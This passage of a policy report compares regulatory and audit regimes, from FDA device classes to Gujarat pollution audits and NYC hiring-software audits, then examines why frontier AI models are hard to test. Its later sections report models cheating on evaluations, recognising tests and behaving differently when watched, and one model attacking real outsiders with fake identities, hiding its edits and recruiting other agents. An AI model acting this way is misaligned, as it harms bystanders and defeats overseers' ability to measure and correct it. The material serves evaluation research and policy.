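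Rogers attributes this to legal liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many makers of class II devices a defence against lawsuits, which they lost when their devices moved to class I. Large companies, which had the most to lose in court, then filed more patents that mentioned safety, and their injury rates improved more than those of small companies. In 2015 the FDA relaxed the rules for devices whose makers had no such defence to lose, and safety didn't change. These two results make his explanation fairly convincing. They also support Weil's argument for making AI developers liable, but confirm its main weakness, which is that firms that can't pay large damages respond less.

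The effect on safety also depended on a device type's age. Rogers estimates that moving a type from class III to class II tended to raise the share of serious events among all reported problems if the type had been in use for less than about 30 years, and to lower it if the type was older. For moves from class II to class I, the turning point was about 63 years. He infers these ages from fairly few cases, so they are rough. A plausible reason for the pattern is that once engineers know how a product fails, they can write standards that prevent those failures, which leaves less for reviewers to find before sale.

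The FDA chose these device types because they seemed relatively safe, so the results don't show what would happen if it relaxed the rules for other devices. Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022) uses an early version of the study to argue more broadly that the similarity test ties new devices to old ones, so makers avoid newer technology that might be safer and cheaper. Supporters of stricter rules object that the same test can let a device through without evidence from patients, and both criticisms seem right.

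### AI-enabled medical devices

AI-enabled medical devices are the largest group of AI systems that already need permission before sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that 78 percent of the cleared devices are for radiology. A typical product might mark a suspicious area on a scan for a doctor to check.

Nearly all of these devices enter the market through the similarity route, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). This route doesn't require tests on new patients. Instead, a maker can compare its program with an older one, whose maker compared it with something older still. If nobody tested the first device well, the later ones can also reach the market without good evidence.

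In a JAMA Health Forum study, Lee and colleagues matched 950 authorised devices with the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of these. About 43 percent of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

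Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Another explanation is that they sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. The study didn't adjust for how widely each device was used, so differences in use could also affect its result on validation.

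In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link between the lack of a clinical study and recalls. They examined 903 devices and found that makers had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent for those with one. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that a typical device had a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7 percent chance with one. The uncertainty around each estimate is much larger than the difference between the two.

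Hardware may explain part of the original difference. Ren and colleagues report recalls for 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1 percent of stand-alone programs. A recall can therefore have little to do with the AI. A reported study may also provide little evidence of how well a device works. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers the same 43 recalled devices. Thirteen had a clinical study, and only four of those studies gave details of their design.

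Few AI devices have been recalled so far, but few have evidence that they help patients. A low recall rate is weak evidence of safety when nobody has measured outcomes. A program that misses one more tumour in every 20 than a good radiologist would may never be recalled, because each missed tumour looks like an ordinary human error.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

The EU's Code of Practice for AI already has an exception that closely resembles the similarity route, covering models that are similar to an accepted one. The exception saves money on minor updates, but a series of them could produce a model very different from the last one an outsider tested. Two versions can also have similar designs but very different capabilities. Requiring a full evaluation after a fixed number of updates or a fixed period could limit the problem.

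Rogers' findings give little support for exempting frontier models from review. The safety gains he found came from device types that had been in use for decades, while ChatGPT appeared only in 2022. If the pattern holds for AI, legislators should require the most testing now and relax the rules as developers learn how models fail. That would reverse the usual proposal to start with light rules and tighten them later. However, strict early rules would be useful only if the required tests find the dangers.

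Medicines also have a defined purpose, which general-purpose models lack. Isakov and colleagues could set a standard for each illness because they had figures on the harm that illness does. Nobody has comparable figures for the cyberattacks or biological weapons that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

The low cost estimates for frontier developers, often well under 1 percent of the investment, are based on evaluations that take weeks. Requiring trials that measure effects on people, as drug law does, would cost far more and delay each release by months or years. But a frontier developer has fewer failed products to pay for than a drug company, since it can usually retrain a model or add safeguards instead of abandoning it.

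A patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and most of the risk, and has a doctor to advise them, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Customers can't be expected to weigh that danger for themselves, so the case for some outside check is stronger than it is for many medicines.

Large AI services could discover rare problems faster than drug companies do. A model with 100 million users will show a one-in-a-million failure about 100 times if each user meets the relevant situation once, but someone has to collect the reports. The FDA's database of device problems holds about 9.7 million reports, and Rogers could not have measured the effect of lighter rules without it. The new American laws on frontier models require reports only of serious incidents, so researchers would have no similar data if a legislature later changed the rules for AI.

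## Whether outside audits find problems and get them fixed

Outside audits can find problems and get them fixed, but auditors may hide what they find if the company they examine chooses and pays them. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. Changing who chose and paid the auditors, and checking their work, cut false reports by about 80 percent and led the dirtiest factories to pollute less. AI audits have a much shorter record. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and nobody can tell whether hiring there has become fairer.

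### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the rules, an auditor can't examine the same factory more than three years in a row and can lose its certificate for filing a false report.

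In practice the audit reports were nearly worthless. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about $480 for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator didn't trust the reports and barely reviewed them. Industry groups sued unsuccessfully to end the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

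The researchers and the regulator then tried out new rules on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 they put about half the factories, chosen at random, under a system that differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of $900 from a common pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings, typically about 10 days after the audit.
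- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
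|---|---|---|
| According to the re-checks | 56 percent | 62 percent |
| According to the auditors | 85 percent | 67 percent |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |

The auditors working under the old rules seem to have invented figures that wouldn't attract attention. They reported soot and dust levels between 75 and 100 percent of the limit at 73 percent of factories. The re-checks found only 19 percent of factories in that range and 59 percent over the limit.

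In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. They were more willing to report violations where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how much readings vary.) For one common measure of organic waste in water, a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average at the time was 191 and the limit was 30. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

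The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than 10 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power over 70 percent of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to fear from an honest report, and they were the ones that reduced their pollution.

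The result on pollution is less certain than the result on false reports, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings cuts the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Water pollution fell, but air pollution showed no clear change. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but their figures leave out some of what factories spent on cleaning up. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the re-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

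### Which of the changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some weaker evidence on the accuracy bonus and the re-checks. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to what they reported under the old rules. Auditors who had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they suspected that someone might check those too.

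The changes also depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. Re-checks do little if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. Random assignment removes that incentive, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements may still make them up. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part of the reform might gain very little.

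Some further evidence on who should pay auditors comes from financial markets. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. This supports Stout's comparison of AI verifiers to credit-rating agencies.

### Random safety inspections in California

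Government inspections avoid the conflict of interest, because the company neither chooses nor pays the inspector. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked.

The inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs, Levine (2012) told Congress. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings. This is evidence against the claim that inspections seriously damage businesses, though it doesn't rule out small losses.

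Costs fell more than injuries did. If each injury led to one claim, the average claim became about 19 percent cheaper (0.74 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.81), so inspections may have prevented more of the serious injuries than the minor ones. A few very expensive claims could also produce this difference.

The study is good evidence that outside checks can make people safer. But workplace inspectors look for hazards they understand well, such as a saw without a guard, and the employer can usually fix them at once. An AI auditor who finds that a model sometimes deceives its users may not be able to suggest a quick fix.

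### The breast implants that passed

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet medical standards. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). The German company TÜV Rheinland, acting as PIP's notified body, had certified them.

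Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) explains that PIP had appointed TÜV to audit its quality system. The audit covered PIP's procedures and did not routinely include opening finished implants to analyse the gel. A manufacturer with the right procedures on paper could therefore pass while using the wrong silicone.

One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and sued TÜV, since PIP was by then insolvent. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to read such records, test devices or make surprise visits. It had to investigate only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court agreed that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left national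 courts to decide whether patients could sue (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

Courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while German courts rejected similar claims. TÜV won an appeal in France in 2015, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021. Certifiers have less reason to look for fraud when they can't predict whether they will have to pay for missing it.

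A single scandal shows that an audit of procedures can overlook fraud, but not how often certifiers miss it. An AI auditor who read only a developer's safety procedures could make the same mistake.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on software to screen job applicants have had to get it independently audited every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

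The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If a program advances 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law also doesn't require employers to act if an audit reveals a disparity. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

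Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

It is hard to say how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers a program only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other evidence, including people's judgement. The law can therefore apply to one employer and not to another that uses the same program. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to explain its decision. A missing audit might mean that the employer uses no such software, considers itself exempt, has put the audit somewhere hard to find or is ignoring the law. The study calls this "null compliance".

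If the law covered 40 of the 391 employers, the 18 audits would mean that 45 percent had complied, but if it covered 150, only 12 percent had. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer to the truth.

The published results are also hard to interpret. Nearly all of them show ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the programs are fair or that employers with worse results kept them secret. Publishing a bad result could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the largest fine under the law, which is about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

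Auditors may also struggle to get the evidence they need. Most employers rent the software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see how it works or what data its maker trained it on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify how an auditor should get access to the software. They also don't specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

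The city did little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, and 75 percent of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

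Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations involved audit quality, auditor independence, methods and how companies posted the results. Their employer sells such audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. All 32 companies in the comparison had published an audit, so it doesn't show how many others should have done so.

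The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. Relying on complaints leaves a large gap, because applicants who never hear about the software are unlikely to complain about it.

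Local Law 144 has created some business for auditors and made some information about hiring software public. It is poor evidence against audits in general, because it lets employers decide whether they need an audit and does not require them to act on a bad result.

### Naming companies in public

Publicity can sometimes get a fault fixed without a law. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. All three did worst on darker-skinned women.

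In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test. By then all three companies had released new versions that made fewer mistakes, with the biggest improvement for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, made more mistakes with this group than any of the three.

The study's results suggest, but don't prove, that naming companies encouraged them to improve. The first audit didn't include Amazon's and Kairos's programs, so the study can't show how much those programs had changed. The three named companies might have improved without being named, or focused their improvements on the kind of photographs used in the test.

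The researchers had advantages that most auditors of frontier developers lack. They chose which companies to examine, took no money from them and tested products that anyone could buy. Their result was a simple number that reporters and customers could understand. An auditor who needs confidential records depends on the developer's permission, unless a law requires access.

### How the Illinois audits compare

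The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It gives the auditor access to all materials the auditor reasonably needs. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit rules don't stop it from hiring a more lenient one the next year.

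| | Who chooses and pays | Re-checks of the auditor's work | Standard | Consequence of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | No regular re-checks | Pollution limits | Little, since the regulator distrusted the reports |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment; a common pool pays | A fifth of readings | Pollution limits | Closure or loss of power for the worst polluters |
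| New York City | The employer | One review of 32 companies' audits | Impact ratio with no minimum | None under this law |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | None required | The act's duties and the developer's own safety framework | Publication with redactions; possible fines |

The Illinois law looks more like the old rules in Gujarat than the new ones in how auditors are chosen, who pays them and whether their work is re-checked. It is stronger than Local Law 144 in other ways. A large developer can't avoid an audit by deciding that its model plays only a small part in a decision, and it can be fined for not following the act's requirements.

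Re-checking these audits could be hard. A developer may stop its auditor from copying documents or taking notes away, so a second auditor might have to start over. The developer may also remove trade secrets and security details from the copy of the report it sends to the state.

Brundage and colleagues recommend some safeguards that the act doesn't require. They want standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors.

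Changing who pays, which they want policymakers to explore urgently, would solve only part of the problem. Under an industry levy, developers would no longer pay their auditors directly. But if developers could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would still get more work. A legislature copying Gujarat would also have a public body assign the auditors.

Assigning auditors to developers would be harder with so few to choose from. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects the act's requirements to considerably limit the number of qualified candidates at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may have no auditing experience. A new auditor would also need time to learn how a developer works. For complex businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than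 one year.

Re-checks would probably be affordable. If repeating a fifth of a $1 million audit cost a fifth as much, it would add $200,000. The choice of re-checker would matter, because a rival auditor might exaggerate faults to win business, or go easy in the hope of similar treatment later. Gujarat used engineering colleges that never audited the factories in the study. A university or a government testing institute could re-check AI audits.

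Re-checks work best on questions of fact. Just as two people can take readings from the same chimney and compare them, two auditors could check whether a developer ran a promised test before releasing a model, or whether a filter was switched on. But they might honestly disagree about whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, so a conflicting second opinion wouldn't show that the first auditor had been careless or dishonest. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy would therefore make sense only for factual findings.

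The Illinois fines are also small for the companies they cover. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A critical report might cost a developer much more if customers or insurers acted on it, but they would need to see enough of the report to understand what was wrong.

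## Why general-purpose models are hard to test before release

Tests can show that a general-purpose model is dangerous, but even an honest auditor can rarely use them to show that it is safe. This is partly because of practical limits, such as short deadlines, and partly because of unsolved scientific problems.

### Too many uses to sample

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to work out what a clean record proves. If n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. The rule comes from asking which failure rate, p, would leave only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

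(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

A model that completes 3,000 trials without a failure could still fail about once in 1,000 uses, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take 3 million clean trials, and would still allow 1,000 failures in a billion uses. Most failures do little harm, but a single one could be too many if it helped someone make a biological weapon.

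The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, and nobody can draw such a sample before release. A model might fail once in 100 attempts at a task that makes up one in 1,000 real requests. If the test set leaves that task out, running more tests from the same set won't reveal the problem, and a billion real requests will produce about 10,000 of these failures.

Serious failures can be rare and clustered, so a random sample of tests can easily miss them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into third parties' real computer systems. A random sample of 3,000 of those records would have had about a 94 percent chance of missing all three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case and reports that a wider search of 481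 million records found no others as serious. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

The best available remedy is to take test cases from real work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. If a model completed 54,000 independent tasks without a failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about one in 18,000. But that figure would apply only to coding at OpenAI, and would be of little use in predicting how the model advises patients or runs a shop.

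### A low score can reflect a weak test

A test records what a model did with one set of instructions, tools and computing time. Someone with better tools or more patience may get more out of the same model. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability, and too little of it can make a dangerous model look harmless. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in mid-2026 that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable models appeared and how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

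A time limit can make a test understate what a model can do. AISI's hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that an AI agent has to break into. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded at least six of the 11 as failures.

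Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability. A model that happens to find the answer in a stray file, for example, can pass without having the skill being tested. A model might also do badly on purpose. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked for this by having an AI system review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote while working. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating.

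Testers can reduce these errors by trying several methods, letting runs continue until extra computing stops improving the score, and reading the records for signs of cheating. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per run, 100 such runs would cost about $43,000, a small part of a $1 million audit. But testers cannot prove they have found a model's upper limit, because someone may discover a better technique after release.

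### The product keeps changing

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers and customers keep changing models. Further training is a particular problem for open-weight models. In October 2026 AISI published an assessment of specialised protein models whose makers had removed dangerous material from the training data. Removing it worked without much harming the models' other abilities, but AISI found that fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, might undo the effect. A test of the original model would miss this weakness.

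A finding can also become outdated when the product stays the same. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for producing "universal jailbreaks", which bypass a model's safeguards for many different requests. The technique worked even against the best-defended systems. Evaluators would have needed to recheck any earlier finding that such a system's safeguards were sound.

Developers can repeat automated tests after every change to a model they host. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks it found in earlier testing, which stops old faults from returning but doesn't find new ones. For open-weight models, testers can fine-tune a copy for harmful purposes and judge the original by the result, but they still have to guess how much effort an attacker would make.

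### Models that recognise a test

Test environments contain clues that real workplaces lack. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it ran an AI agent in a sealed environment on the institute's research system. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

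If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test result is a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study by AISI researchers, measured both recognition and behaviour. They gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and notes on earlier failed attempts. They watched for supply-chain attacks on outsiders, in which a model tries to put malicious code into software that other people use. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver such code, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that the simulation had made up the results of its actions. Anthropic makes the Mythos and Opus models, and OpenAI makes the others.

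| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that results were made up |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 percent | Under 10 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent | 89 percent |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 percent | Under 10 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent | 24 percent |
| Opus 5 | 1 percent | Under 10 percent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent | Under 10 percent |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 percent | Under 10 percent |
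| GPT-5.5 | 0 percent | Under 10 percent |

A model that recognises a test may behave worse or better than it would in real use. If it thinks its target is fake, it may attack when it would leave a real one alone, so GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent attack rate may be too high. A model may also behave well because it realises that the testers are checking its conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Anthropic's later models raised it much more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

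If a model can recognise tests, testers could greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves. For example, a model might misbehave in 20 percent of the situations it takes for real, but never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2 percent. If the next version recognises 99 percent, the measured rate will fall to 0.2 percent, even though the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

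Testers need to observe what a model does, because its answers about what it would do can be unreliable. In one experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models often attacked an outsider in situations where, when asked directly, they said the attack would harm a real person.

Testers can make their simulations more realistic and check the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, but neither method is reliable yet. AISI had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of a separate experiment because the model recognised the simulation too often. The reasoning comes from the model being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify it. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that the scenario isn't real. By the same logic, testers should give less weight to good behaviour from a model that has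 noticed the test.

### Little time and limited access

AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model about a week after the tests began. AISI's results appeared on 1 December. Four days leave little time to study the first results and design a better test, even though testers can run many copies of a model at once.

Outside testers may also be unable to publish what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose how far they depended on the missing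 evidence, but readers can't check the reasoning.

This arrangement was better than many. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. The terms of these assessments usually stay secret, so the public may never learn that a company softened or withheld a bad result.

Developers can improve testing at little expense by answering written questions about how they trained the model and prepared it for testing. OpenAI did so for GPT-5, and METR said the answers made it more confident that its results weren't misleading. Testers still have to rely on the company's honesty. A law could go further and guarantee them a minimum amount of time and access, though any extra weeks before release would add the costs of delay.

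### Tests wear out

A test that every new model passes can no longer show which one is more capable. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a test network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks of this kind contained a deliberate weak point for the model to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had none.

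GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the range on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore don't show that a customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-defended company. They are strong evidence that the model can do difficult hacking without human help, but they don't show how much more it can do.

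At the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured, models' time horizons would grow about 2.6-fold in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. The researchers also concluded that capabilities were getting harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less, far below the 27-hour horizon of the best public models.

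Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because METR pays people to do them first. If three people each attempted 100 tasks of 27 hours, the work would take 8,100 hours, or between four and five years of full-time work for one person. Tasks twice as long would take twice as many hours.

Some tests are still hard enough to measure further improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges Irregular rated "hard", up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated "elite", the top category.

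Money can pay for harder tests of this kind, in which a computer can check whether the model succeeded, but work that requires judgement is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Experts had to read the designs to judge them. Because nobody can score such work quickly and reliably, testers may notice late when models become good at it.

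### Testing can harm bystanders

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* found that the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all.

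In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and some later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

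AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when a general security system flagged unusual traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm, but AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. A mistake in some of the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means, though Mythos 5 sometimes broke the rules even when its instructions were correct.

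In October AISI published its investigation of why this happened. Mythos 5 had often written that the maintainer was a simulated character, and gave poor reasons for thinking so. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode in a simulation and edited the model's notes to include as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

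Better instructions would have reduced the danger but not eliminated it. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent as it works.

Safer tests may be less informative. A model tested without internet access lacks tools that a real attacker would have, so it may look less capable than it is. A simulated internet may also contain more clues that it is a test. AISI hopes that finer controls on what a model can reach will keep tests realistic, but testers will probably have to give up some realism for safety.

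### Danger before release

Developers use new models internally before they sell them, often with access to valuable code and computers. A test just before release is too late to prevent problems during that period. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal research, and one of the four incidents that Anthropic found involved an early version of its Opus 4.6 model. That incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

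Internal use may also speed up the development of more dangerous models. Newsroom America reports that METR's redacted study found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

Developers can test a model before most of their staff use it, limit what it can access, and monitor what it does. California's AB 1 would legally require such early testing. The Mythos 5 case exposed a weakness in monitoring. Anthropic studied a similar incident of its own and concluded that its monitoring system would probably have missed it, because the model's false reasoning made the attack look acceptable. AISI has begun trying to defeat companies' internal monitors to find such gaps.

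Testing a model before internal use can't cover the training period, when the model may already be acting in simulated workplaces. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but the model keeps changing after each test.

### What money and access can fix

A tester with unlimited money and full access to a developer's systems would not have to rush, or guess which version customers were using. It could continue each test until the score stopped rising, repeat the tests after each update, and examine models that only staff use. It could also build secure test environments, which would remove most of the danger to bystanders. Legislators could achieve much of this now by giving testers a right to time and access and by paying for public testing.

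A tester can't list every use of a model, predict what strangers would do with a downloaded copy, or be sure that a model that behaved well had not detected that it was being tested. Better tools for examining a model's internal workings might help with the last problem by letting testers look for the cause of a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Until researchers solve these problems, a law that treats a passed test as proof of safety will sometimes allow the release of dangerous models.

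### Arguing that a model is safe enough

One response is to require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. AISI has worked on safety cases for AI since 2024. The developer has to explain why its test results justify a release, not just report them.

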